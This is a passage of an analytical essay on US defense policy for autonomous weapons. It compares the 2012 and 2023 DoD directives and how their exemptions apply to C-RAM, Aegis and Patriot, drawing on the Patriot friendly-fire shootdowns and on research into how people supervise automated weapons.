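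Whichever of them is right, Patriot met the definition on paper because it had a working abort command. The command was useful only to someone who realized that the track was false and that "ready" meant "fire." The 2023 directive addresses part of this problem by requiring controls to make clear, for example, which actions operators need to take and which the system will perform. The 2012 text also required understandable controls but didn't give this example.

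Scharre finds it encouraging that in both incidents operators quickly regained control of Patriot and kept single mistakes from becoming what he calls "mass fratricide." The danger was real, because Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defense, and they launched nothing more in that war. These interventions satisfy the looser reading of "unacceptable levels of damage," which requires operators only to stop a series of mistakes, but under the stricter reading they came too late both times.

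### Hawley's findings on Patriot crews

The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, but they look rarer relative to the opportunities for error. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An operator had to quickly catch an extremely rare mistake.

Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defense artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He also worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation," according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The laboratory's team spent most of the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train and operate.

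Hawley, who worked on the project, concludes that people are very poor at supervising automated weapons. Their attention fades when nothing unusual happens for hours, and a long run of successes discourages them from checking the system. Operators who no longer carry out engagements themselves are slower to notice a problem and take over. Supervision therefore requires more expertise than manual control but gives operators less practice.

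Patriot made these problems worse because its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. The Army added to the problems after the 1991 Gulf War by reducing its crews' experience and training. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

Hawley's case is stronger because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, in a working paper that drew on existing research into automation. Two shootdowns alone would be weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. He recalls a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Hawley acknowledges that such research is good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make but weak at predicting how many or when.

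### Whether training, doctrine and settings restore control

The British inquiry gives some support to the view that a person can stop an engagement in time. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. Commanders can change this training. A doctrine of waiting before firing would probably have saved the Tornado, without unusual skill from the crew.

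*Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had very little time and information to overrule Patriot's classifications. That seems too strong for the Tornado shootdown, given the inquiry's findings about delay. The argument is more persuasive for ballistic missiles, which may arrive too soon for a crew to delay firing.

The Army made changes after the shootdowns. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links to higher headquarters and software that better identifies and classifies aircraft. Hawley adds that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question its classifications. Scharre considers the faults behind the shootdowns corrected. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not substantially longer and that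 soldiers still left their posts before becoming truly proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

There were also problems that training could not fix. Testers had found before the war that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor taught operators about it. *Machine Failing* blames a development process in which soldiers tried the system only when it was nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Because operator-supervised weapons are defined by what their design lets operators do, such flaws matter at least as much as the crew's alertness.

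Aegis, like Patriot, has been involved in friendly fire. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how an Aegis cruiser hit one American jet and narrowly missed another in December 2024, after a Houthi attack with drones and cruise missiles. The ship's strike group had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier.

Switching to semi-automatic mode is the surest way to restore human control, but it makes Patriot a semi-autonomous weapon, so it does not show that people can supervise an autonomous one. It is also less suited to heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control but acknowledged that such attacks would need a largely automatic design. Hawley agrees that operators who control the system too tightly could be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

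## The 2012 local-defense exemption applied to C-RAM, Aegis and Patriot

The local-defense exemption, paragraph 4.c.(2) of the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, let human-supervised autonomous weapons, which fire unless their crew stops them, avoid senior review. It applied only when the weapons chose and attacked targets other than people, and only for "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks." The department's 2017 revision left the paragraph unchanged, so this wording applied from November 2012 until January 2023.

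### Five conditions

The paragraph contains five conditions, and a use must meet all of them:

- People supervise the weapon and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- The weapon does not select humans as targets.
- The defense is local.
- The weapon is intercepting an attack that leaves people too little time to respond ("time-critical") or involves too many threats for them to handle ("saturation").
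- The weapon provides either "static defense of manned installations" or "onboard defense of manned platforms."

The 2012 glossary doesn't define "time-critical," "saturation," "local defense," "static defense" or "manned installation." The explanations of the first two terms therefore follow ordinary military usage. The glossary does define an unmanned platform as one without "the human operator physically onboard," so a manned platform presumably has its operator aboard.

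The word "intercept" also limits the exemption. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, recounts a visit to Israel by Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief and one of the three officials responsible for senior reviews. Kendall sat in a tank fitted with Trophy, a system that automatically shoots down incoming rockets. His hosts fired a rocket-propelled grenade a few meters to one side, and Trophy intercepted it. Kendall then wondered about automating the next step, having the tank fire back at the source of the attack.

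On an American tank, the first function would meet the conditions, because a crewed vehicle would be using its own equipment to stop an attack that is over almost at once. Automatic return fire would not meet them, because it does not intercept anything and would often target the person who fired. The Army would have needed senior approval for automatic return fire even if it used the same sensors as the first function.

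### An exemption for uses, not weapons

The 2012 directive exempts weapons "intended to be used in a manner that falls within" the exempt classes rather than listing approved weapons, so the same gun may be exempt in one place and not in another. A Phalanx defending a crewed destroyer meets the last condition, but a Phalanx on an uncrewed boat doesn't. Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that, under the 2012 text, the Pentagon needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle.

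Early readers tended to explain the exemption by naming kinds of weapons. Six days after Carter signed the directive, Gubrud (2012) wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the exemption "presumably" referred to systems that intercept missiles and projectiles. *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, compared the exemption to Human Rights Watch's own category of "automatic weapons defense systems," which sense an incoming munition and respond automatically to neutralize it. Examples of the category included Phalanx and C-RAM.

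Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons but did not object to this exemption. It regarded such defenses as automatic because they carry out a preprogrammed sequence in a structured environment. But the exemption is broader than the category it had in mind. The 2012 wording does not limit the targets to munitions, so a supervised weapon may also fire automatically at an attacking boat or aircraft.

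There is also some tension in Human Rights Watch's position. The group counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person technically supervises it, but in too limited a way to be effective. Phalanx comes close to this when it fires at a very fast missile detected late, since the operator may have no time to check the target. The group can leave Phalanx out of its proposed ban only by treating the simplicity of the gun's task as more important than the operator's chance to intervene.

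### Two routes past the senior review

Weapons already in service in 2012 avoided senior review for two independent reasons. The first is that nothing in the 2012 directive requires another review once a weapon has passed the two approval points, before formal development and before fielding. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot had passed both by the mid-1980s. C-RAM was much newer, but the Army had fielded its intercept component between 2005 and 2007, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* (2011), a page from an Army handbook of weapon systems.

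Timing is a weaker reason for later versions of the same weapons. The C-RAM page also projected a first, limited production run of an "Increment 1" for late 2011, a year before the directive. As Scharre notes, the 2012 text defined neither "formal development" nor "fielding." It was therefore unclear how much the Army could change a weapon before the result counted as a new one being fielded.

The other reason was that the ordinary uses of these weapons fit an exempt class, which covered new weapons as well as old ones. If the Army had begun designing a gun in 2015 to protect occupied bases from mortar fire, and the crew could stop the gun from firing, it would have been exempt just as C-RAM was.

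The second reason matters more because of Enclosure 4 of the 2012 directive, which assigns responsibilities. It requires the heads of the combatant commands, who direct US forces in the field, to ensure that weapons "are not employed or modified to operate" outside the exempt classes without specific approval. The rule has no exception for legacy weapons. A Patriot battery could stay in service without review, but a commander needed the three officials' approval to use it in a way no exemption covered.

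Enclosure 4 refers commanders to paragraph 4.d, which requires approval before formal development and before fielding, but a commander who changes the use of a fielded weapon is at neither stage. The sensible reading is that the change of use itself requires approval, because otherwise the rule would not cover the weapons commanders already have.

### The three systems, mode by mode

The result for each system depends first on its mode. Aegis has four modes, which *Army of None* describes from a visit to the Navy's training center at Dahlgren, Virginia. In Manual, sailors work through the engagement themselves. Semi-Auto and Auto SM automate progressively more of the process, but a person must still act before the ship fires. In Auto-Special, the ship fires on any threat that meets the criteria unless someone stops it.

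Crews can mix these settings. They might use Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may give less warning. Patriot's mode can also differ by threat. The battery that shot down the Navy F/A-18 in 2003 was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but required an operator's approval to engage anti-radiation missiles. A ship or battery can therefore be semi-autonomous against some targets and autonomous against others at the same time.

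There is less evidence about C-RAM. A 2007 briefing by Raytheon, which makes the land-based Phalanx gun, lists its operation as "Man-in-the-loop, Autonomous Or Integrated." This suggests that the land version kept the ship version's automatic mode. But "autonomous" appears beside "integrated," so it may only mean that the gun can work apart from a larger network. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown used the word in that sense for a Patriot battery separated from its headquarters.

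The table shows how the 2012 wording probably applies to each system.

| Question | C-RAM | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which modes must a person act before the weapon fires? | Operator-fired mode | Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM | Semi-automatic mode |
| Do those modes need the local-defense exemption? | No, if the operator selects each target or specific group | No, on the same condition | No, on the same condition |
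| In which mode does the weapon fire unless stopped? | Automatic mode, if the land version kept it | Auto-Special | Automatic mode |
| Can people supervise that mode? | Yes by design, but they cannot recall rounds already fired | Yes, with a firing key and an in-flight abort | Yes, with a launcher standby setting and an in-flight abort |
| Does it avoid selecting humans? | Yes, against rockets and shells | Yes, against missiles and aircraft | Yes, against missiles and aircraft |
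| Is the defense local? | Yes, because the gun protects the base around it | Yes for the ship itself, unclear for other ships | Yes for a base beside the battery, unclear for one miles away |
| Is the attack time-critical or a saturation attack? | Yes, because rounds arrive within seconds | Yes for a sea-skimming missile or a large raid, but not for one slow aircraft far away | Yes for ballistic missiles, but it depends on the situation for aircraft |
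| Is it static defense of a manned installation or onboard defense of a manned platform? | Yes at an occupied base | Yes when the ship defends itself | Yes at an occupied base, but not for troops on the move |

Aegis has the best claim to meet the supervision condition. A key-operated switch can cut the voltage the ship needs to launch anything, regardless of the software's commands. In simulated engagements at Dahlgren, sailors kept the switch off until Captain Pete Galluch, the center's commander, ordered them to turn it on. Aegis then fired in Auto-Special mode within a few seconds, and an officer immediately turned the switch off again. In the last run, the crew destroyed their own simulated missile in flight. On a real ship, only the captain may activate settings like Auto-Special, unless the captain delegates that authority in writing to the officer on watch.

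In the demonstration, the simulated threat was already on the screen when Galluch gave the order, so a person had arguably selected it, and the engagement might count as semi-autonomous even in Auto-Special. In a real raid, though, the crew would probably leave the switch on, and the ship could then fire at missiles that appeared afterward.

The visit also helps show when an attack is time-critical. Using Manual, the crew identified a threat, decided to engage it and fired in well under a minute. Galluch said manual control works well against one or two threats. But a watch of ten or twelve people can miss something if cruise missiles arrive from several directions while the ship is also fighting small boats and controlling aircraft. Aegis crews prepare a separate set of rules for such attacks, called "saturation" doctrine, a name that closely matches the wording of the exemption.

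By that standard, a single aircraft that gives the crew five minutes to decide is not making a time-critical or saturation attack. Under the 2012 text, a captain who planned to leave Auto-Special on against such aircraft would have needed approval, even to defend their own ship.

### Aegis defending other ships

A destroyer escorting an aircraft carrier may have to shoot down a missile heading for the carrier. If a person selects the missile, the destroyer's weapon system is semi-autonomous and needs no other exemption. In Auto-Special mode, the local-defense exemption depends on whether protecting the carrier counts as "onboard defense of manned platforms."

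The 2012 exemption is most naturally read as covering a ship that defends itself with the weapons it carries. A looser reading could also include a crew using its ship's weapons to defend other ships nearby. The 2023 text supports the narrower reading because it added "networked" defense of crewed platforms, which would have been largely unnecessary if the 2012 exemption had already let one ship fire automatically to defend another. This evidence isn't conclusive, since officials sometimes revise a rule just to make it clearer.

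The looser reading better fits the purpose of the old limit. Scharre explains that the 2012 text kept supervised weapons in the same place as people, who could shut a weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. An Aegis destroyer has its crew aboard to do this even when the incoming missile is headed for another ship.

The narrower reading also has a practical problem. When ships sail close together, a crew may not know which ship a missile is heading for until very late. A captain who could use Auto-Special only against missiles aimed at the captain's own ship would have to wait to find out, but the mode is meant for situations where there is no time to wait. The 2012 wording is unclear for ships in close formation, but there is a good case that it covers automatic fire. The case weakens with distance, because defending a ship far beyond the horizon is hard to describe as local.

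Aegis ships that can intercept ballistic missiles may also protect a base or city on land. The exemption would not normally cover such a ship if it fired automatically at a missile heading for a city, because the ship would not be providing onboard defense of a platform, and a ship at sea would not normally be providing static defense of an installation. The crew would therefore have needed approval to use Auto-Special for this purpose, but not to fire at incoming missiles they had each selected themselves.

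### Patriot covering a distant site, a city or an army on the move

Patriot's automatic mode clearly fits the exemption when the battery is on the occupied base it protects and fires at ballistic missiles. A battery defending itself probably fits too, if a crewed battery in a fixed position counts as a manned installation. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was attacking their battery. If the battery had been in automatic mode, its intended use would have met the 2012 conditions even though the target was a friendly aircraft, because the exemption depends on what the users intend the weapon to do.

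Patriot's official mission is broader than this. *PATRIOT Advanced Capability–3 (PAC-3)*, a page in a US Army weapons handbook, describes the system as protecting "ground forces and critical assets at all echelons."

One such asset might be an occupied base several miles from the battery. According to Scharre, the 2023 text dropped a requirement that a supervised weapon be in the same place as people and newly allowed networked defense from outside an installation. If he is right, automatic defense of the distant base would have needed senior approval under the 2012 text. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 text, so his view is good evidence of what the drafters meant.

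But the 2012 directive never expressly requires the weapon and the installation to be in the same place. Readers have to infer this from "local" and "static," and the directive specifies no distance for either word. Scharre's reason for the requirement also fits Patriot poorly, because the battery's crew is close enough to shut it down even if the base is farther away. The 2012 wording leaves this case unclear, though the drafting history suggests that a cautious commander should have asked for approval.

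A city is full of people, but few officers would call it a manned installation, a phrase that suggests a base or similar facility. If the city contained an occupied base or military port, the Army could describe the battery as defending that facility. The wording doesn't fit defense of the city itself, so automatic fire for that purpose would have needed approval. The exemption therefore covers soldiers on a base more readily than civilians in their homes, a strange result that may have arisen because the drafters were not thinking about cities.

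Moving troops fall outside the wording even more plainly. *Army of None* reports that during the advance on Baghdad in 2003, Patriot units spread out in a line along the main highway instead of in their usual, wider pattern. At least one, the unit that shot down the F/A-18, was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. A column on a road is not an installation, and a Patriot launcher is not aboard the vehicles it protects. The exemption would have covered the unit's defense of itself, and perhaps of a camp where the troops had stopped, but not its defense of the column, which was one way the Army had actually used Patriot.

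The Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode, so Patriot batteries can rely on the semi-autonomous exemption for all of these tasks. The gaps in the local-defense exemption would have mattered if a commander had switched the automatic mode back on.

### Automatic fire at a crewed aircraft

The 2012 wording allows a supervised weapon to shoot down a crewed aircraft automatically, even though this is likely to kill people. The exemption rules out "selecting humans as targets," but the target here is the aircraft. Scharre says the 2023 phrase "materiel targets" kept the substance of the earlier wording, and he includes aircraft among the objects that a supervised weapon may attack.

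The 2012 drafters probably did not intend the local-defense exemption's wording to protect people inside vehicles and aircraft as well. A critic could argue that they did, because the next paragraph, which exempts non-lethal weapons such as radar jammers, uses the phrase "materiel targets" and the local-defense exemption does not. But air defense weapons exist partly to shoot down crewed aircraft. A rule against automatically hitting anything with a person inside would have been a major restriction, and the drafters would surely have stated it directly.

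Gubrud summarized the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." This makes the policy sound more protective than it is, because the targeted machine may carry a crew of two or hundreds of passengers.

Raytheon's briefing lists test targets for Phalanx that include missiles, mortar rounds, small boats, several types of crewed aircraft and a swimmer, though the gun may have tracked some of these without firing. Under the 2012 text, a captain could plan to let Phalanx fire automatically at an attacking boat if the other conditions were met, but automatic fire at a swimmer would have needed approval because the exemption excluded selecting humans as targets.

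The requirement of a time-critical or saturation attack protects an aircraft's occupants more than the ban on selecting humans does. It rules out automatic fire at an aircraft that is merely approaching, or that the weapon's crew has plenty of time to identify. But it cannot prevent a mistake about what the aircraft is doing. In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that they believed was an Iranian fighter closing on them.

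*Army of None* argues that more automation might have helped that crew. The airliner was flying a commercial route and broadcasting an identification signal, so Aegis should not have fired at it if it had been following a well-written rule. This is plausible, because a computer would not have been distracted by the simultaneous gun battle with Iranian boats. But the argument assumes that someone would have written the right rule in advance, and the 2012 exemption doesn't specify what such a rule must contain.

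### C-RAM at an unoccupied site

If troops leave a base but the Army keeps a C-RAM gun there to protect the runway and fuel tanks, then on a plain reading the site is no longer a manned installation. Automatic fire would then need approval, even though the gun and the speed of the mortar rounds haven't changed.

The meaning of "manned" is less clear. It could refer to how the Army normally staffs a site or to whether anyone is present when the attack comes. Under the first reading, a base with most of its troops out on patrol and a depot with only two guards would both qualify. The C-RAM operators alone may also be enough to make a site manned, by analogy with the 2012 glossary, which treats a platform as unmanned when its operator is not on board.

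That argument does not hold if the operators control the gun from another base, because nobody would then be at the site, even to shut the gun down by hand. Of the possible uses of C-RAM, this one most clearly needed senior approval under the 2012 text.

Senior officials could reasonably want to decide for themselves whether to accept the risk of using the gun at an empty site, because its rounds could still hit a passing aircraft and firing would save only equipment. The result may seem backward, though, since a malfunction there endangers fewer people on the ground.

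The Army could avoid the question by having the remote operator select each target, which would make the gun semi-autonomous. This might be practical for a single mortar round, since the operator would have about 12 seconds to check it, by the earlier estimate. Checking each round would be much harder in a volley from several directions. The operator could approve fire on the whole volley if it formed a specific target group. But the Army would have needed the three officials' approval or a waiver to let the gun respond automatically to whatever came next.

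## What the 2023 revision changed, and the update ordered in 2026

The 2012 text left it unclear whether an Aegis destroyer needed senior approval to automatically defend a nearby carrier, or whether a Patriot battery needed it to defend a base several miles away. A supervised gun firing automatically from an uncrewed boat clearly did need approval. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts all three uses from this requirement under certain conditions.

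The 2023 revision considerably expanded the exemptions for defensive weapons, but it largely kept the main definitions and the senior review. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that it was "not a major policy change" and was partly meant to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch, which wanted stricter rules, agreed in its 2023 review that the new text kept the basic structure and substance of the old one.

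| Use | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but on an uncrewed platform the design must prevent the weapon from choosing new targets if communications fail | Exempt only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously |
| Supervised autonomous defense of crewed installations | Exempt for local, static defense against time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt on the same terms, and the weapon may be somewhere else |
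| Supervised autonomous defense of crewed platforms | Exempt for local, onboard defense against the same kinds of attack | Exempt for local defense against the same kinds of attack, whether onboard or networked |
| Supervised autonomous defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt if the vehicles or vessels are operationally deployed |
| Autonomous use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets | Exempt | Exempt |

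### Defense over a network

The 2023 text adds "networked defense where the autonomous weapon system is not co-located with the installation" for crewed installations. For crewed platforms, it adds networked defense without further explanation. The glossary doesn't define "networked," but the word ordinarily describes weapons that exchange data with sensors and command posts elsewhere. Scharre says the addition expands the set of supervised weapons the directive permits.

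The addition settles most of the doubtful air defense cases. An Aegis crew may use Auto-Special, the mode in which the ship fires unless someone stops it, to protect a carrier from a sudden or massed attack. A Patriot battery may do the same in automatic mode for a nearby occupied base. The new wording probably also covers the column of troops that Patriot units protected on the way to Baghdad in 2003, since trucks and armored vehicles with people inside are crewed platforms. The exemption still doesn't cover soldiers on foot or cities, except for any bases within them.

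The paragraph still says "local defense", which is awkward when the weapon may be miles away. Both phrases make sense together if "local" describes the area around whatever is under attack, not the weapon's position. On that reading, a distant launcher provides local defense when it stops a missile close to the base. The directive gives no maximum distance, but the reading becomes strained if an Aegis ship intercepts a ballistic missile hundreds of kilometers from the base it is protecting.

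Distance also makes supervision harder. A remote operator depends on a data link to stop the weapon, and an enemy may jam that link. Operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon even when it fails, and the glossary lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. So a networked weapon that keeps firing on new targets after its only operator loses contact doesn't seem to count as supervised. The directive leaves designers to choose a solution, such as making the weapon stop when the link drops or posting someone nearby with a switch.

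### A broader exemption for uncrewed craft

The new exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels." It omits the word "intercept" and, as Scharre notes, is not limited to local defense or to defense against time-critical or saturation attacks.

As a result, an uncrewed vessel has a wider exemption than a crewed one. A speedboat with four people aboard, approaching at 20 meters per second from 4 kilometers away, would take more than three minutes to arrive, which is long enough for an operator to look at it, try the radio and decide. A destroyer's captain who planned to let a gun fire automatically at such boats would have trouble calling the attack time-critical. The operator of an uncrewed vessel wouldn't need to show that it was, because the exemption requires only that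 the gun be supervised, target materiel and be defending the vessel.

The missing word "intercept" matters for automatic return fire, which the exemption for crewed platforms doesn't cover. An uncrewed tank that shoots back at a vehicle carrying a rocket launcher could plausibly be defending itself. But if a soldier fired the rocket from the shoulder, the natural target would be a person, and the exemption for uncrewed platforms would not apply.

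The directive doesn't explain why defending equipment has fewer conditions than defending people. The drafters may have thought an uncrewed craft needs more freedom because nobody aboard can notice a threat. But a remote operator with a poor view of the scene is also more likely to miss a mistake, which is a reason for stricter conditions.

The 2023 text requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, to complete engagements within a time and a geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. The 2012 text limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography." The geographic limit partly makes up for the missing word "local," but a commander may intend a large area.

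The 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles leaves one gap. A C-RAM gun that protects fuel tanks at an abandoned airfield still needs senior approval to fire automatically, because fuel tanks are not vehicles. If the Army parks deployed drones on the runway, it can say that the gun is defending the drones, and the exemption would then apply.

### Weapons with an autonomous mode

The 2023 directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they are "without any modes of operation" in which they are intended to function autonomously. Having a crew that normally selects the targets is no longer enough to qualify Aegis for this exemption, because its Auto-Special mode is autonomous and the Navy intends to use it when necessary.

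The paragraph that exempts semi-autonomous weapons from review also lists three other exemptions, and a weapon that doesn't qualify as semi-autonomous can still qualify under one of those. Scharre therefore goes too far in saying the new language clarifies that a weapon with an autonomous mode "must be reviewed." Aegis can rely on the local-defense exemption, but it can no longer fall back on the semi-autonomous one. The Navy must now be able to justify every automatic use under the local-defense exemption's conditions about the attack and what is being protected.

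The wording is clumsy for shots that a person approves. An Aegis crew might spend five minutes identifying a single hostile aircraft and then fire in a semi-automatic mode. Read literally, neither exemption covers this engagement. Aegis has an autonomous mode, so it isn't exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the attack isn't time-critical, so it doesn't meet the local-defense conditions. But it would be absurd to require senior approval for a shot supervised more carefully than those the directive exempts. The local-defense conditions are better read as applying to targets the weapon selects by itself, so that operator-approved shots don't count against the exemption.

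Patriot is harder to classify because the Army keeps an automatic mode that it no longer uses. Patriot has an autonomous mode if "intended to function" refers to what engineers built the mode to do, but an unused mode may not matter if the phrase refers to how the Army plans to use the weapon. The directive's flow chart supports the reading based on planned use, since it refers to a weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. The reading based on design better fits the apparent purpose of the change, because an operator can switch modes far more quickly than officials can complete a review. The Army can avoid the dispute by disabling the mode or by showing that any automatic use would meet the local-defense conditions.

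### "Materiel targets" in place of "humans"

The 2023 text replaces the 2012 ban on selecting humans as targets with the phrase "materiel targets," which now appears in all three exemptions for autonomous weapons. Because the exemptions now share this wording, critics can no longer cite a difference between them to argue that the local-defense paragraph also protects people inside vehicles and aircraft.

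Human Rights Watch observes that the directive distinguishes between people and equipment mainly by loosening the rules for attacks on equipment. It accepts that an exception for intercepting sudden or massed attacks "may be legitimate," but objects that autonomous attacks on people remain possible with senior approval. Its review mistakenly describes the local-defense exemption as one for semi-autonomous weapons, when the exempt weapons can choose their own targets. It also doesn't discuss networked defense or the exemption for uncrewed craft, the two changes that most expanded what the armed forces may do without review.

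### Modified weapons and the duty to document an exemption

The 2023 glossary defines "formal development" and "fielding," which the 2012 text did not define. For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, a standard decision point in defense acquisition. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation stage. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including sending a prototype to the field, but it excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

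The new text also deals expressly with modifications, but it treats two groups of weapons differently. If officials have already approved an autonomous weapon through the senior review, a new version needs another review when it differs so much that it falls outside what they approved. The relevant differences are in:

- the system's algorithms;
- its intended missions;
- the environments in which it is meant to operate;
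- its intended targets;
- the countermeasures expected from an enemy.

Scharre calls this "a particularly consequential addition." It has little direct effect on legacy weapons, which entered service before senior review existed and so have no earlier approval to compare with. They fall under a separate paragraph, which requires senior review for an autonomous weapon that is a modified version of a weapon never approved under the directive, unless its intended use is exempt. The paragraph sets no minimum size for the modification. An upgrade to Aegis or C-RAM therefore doesn't need senior review if its intended use is exempt, however large the software change.

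Human Rights Watch suggests that the rules on modifications may respond to an older criticism that armed drones had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed for surveillance. It also reports that Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association worries more specific procedures could speed up the development of autonomous weapons by showing developers how to get through the process.

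The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment must now ensure that the department's acquisition guidance requires programs to document the determination that a weapon is exempt. The documentation "should occur" before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre says that under the old directive there was "no box to check" in the acquisition process, so a weapon could pass through it without anyone considering whether it needed review. The new record makes such an omission less likely, and investigators can examine it later. But the directive doesn't require publication or agreement from anyone outside the program. A weapon already in service needs no such record until the armed forces develop or field a new version.

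The services and defense agencies can ask the new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice if they are unsure whether a weapon needs review. The group also supports the senior officials during a review, but it has no power to approve or reject anything. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries involved in reviews, the General Counsel, the chief AI officer, the department's testing director and several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. Scharre sees the group as an answer to a practical problem with the 2012 text, which set out a review but did not say where to start it.

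### Who reviews, and what they check

The officials involved changed slightly. Congress had split the acquisition under secretary's job, so the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering now takes part before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy still takes part both times, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaces the Chairman.

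The 2023 revision gives the senior officials who review weapons more to check. Before development, the design and the plan for using the weapon must account for risks to "non-targets," meaning whatever the commander does not intend to hit. Before fielding, tests must have shown that the department can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its data, environment or use that could cause failures. At both stages, weapons that use AI must conform to the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI. Exempt weapons do not go through these checks by senior officials, but the directive imposes related duties of testing, monitoring and ethical use on every program.

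The 2012 text said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, while the 2023 text says they will provide "sufficient confidence." Scharre and Human Rights Watch consider the new requirement weaker. It describes more accurately what testing achieves, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but it also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives.

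Human Rights Watch is also concerned about the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. The group fears that harm to bystanders from a correctly aimed attack no longer counts. A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The text partly supports the official, since the definition still expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

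### Two deleted safeguards

The 2023 text has no equivalent to the 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets when communications were lost.

The deletion changes little for a drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact, because such a drone has an autonomous mode and needs a different exemption. The old condition was stronger for a drone that might choose new targets by accident, because it required designers to rule out that behavior, whereas the 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. Designers must still minimize failures of every kind, and a weapon that can't finish an engagement as its operator intended must stop or obtain further input. Those duties probably lead a careful engineer to the same design, but the requirement is less explicit.

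The other deletion concerns waivers. The 2012 directive did not let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the legal review, and the 2023 version removes that restriction. It also changes "and" to "or" in the list of officials who may request a waiver. Scharre points out that this lets any one of them ask without the others' agreement.

Weapons still need a legal review when the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. The waiver covers only the requirements in Section 4, which contains the review checklists, and in paragraph 1.2.c, which requires senior approval. It does not cover paragraph 2.9.c, which requires the military departments and other developing organizations to ensure a legal review that addresses the law of war whenever they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The other department directives on acquisition and the law of war that the paragraph cites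 also stay in force.

A waiver can remove the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete. Section 4 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding, both in coordination with the department's General Counsel. Paragraph 2.9.c sets neither deadline. In an emergency, a service might therefore argue that it could complete the review later than the 2012 text allowed, although reviewing a weapon after its first use would defeat the purpose of the review. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, Congress has since added provisions on legal reviews to the previous year's defense act, in the same section that covers notice of waivers.

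### Three upgrades on the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a one-page flow chart to help programs decide whether they need senior review. It starts when someone proposes a weapon, or a modification of one, for formal development or fielding. The program can proceed through ordinary acquisition if any of the following is true:

- The weapon is not substantially different from one that passed an earlier senior review, or its users intend it only as a semi-autonomous weapon.
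- It is a supervised anti-materiel weapon that defends crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It is a supervised anti-materiel weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- It applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets.

If none is true, the senior officials must review the weapon, and the program must stop if they don't approve it. The chart simplifies the exemptions by leaving out "local" for crewed sites and "operationally deployed" for uncrewed craft, so program staff also need to check the full paragraphs. The three upgrades below are hypothetical.

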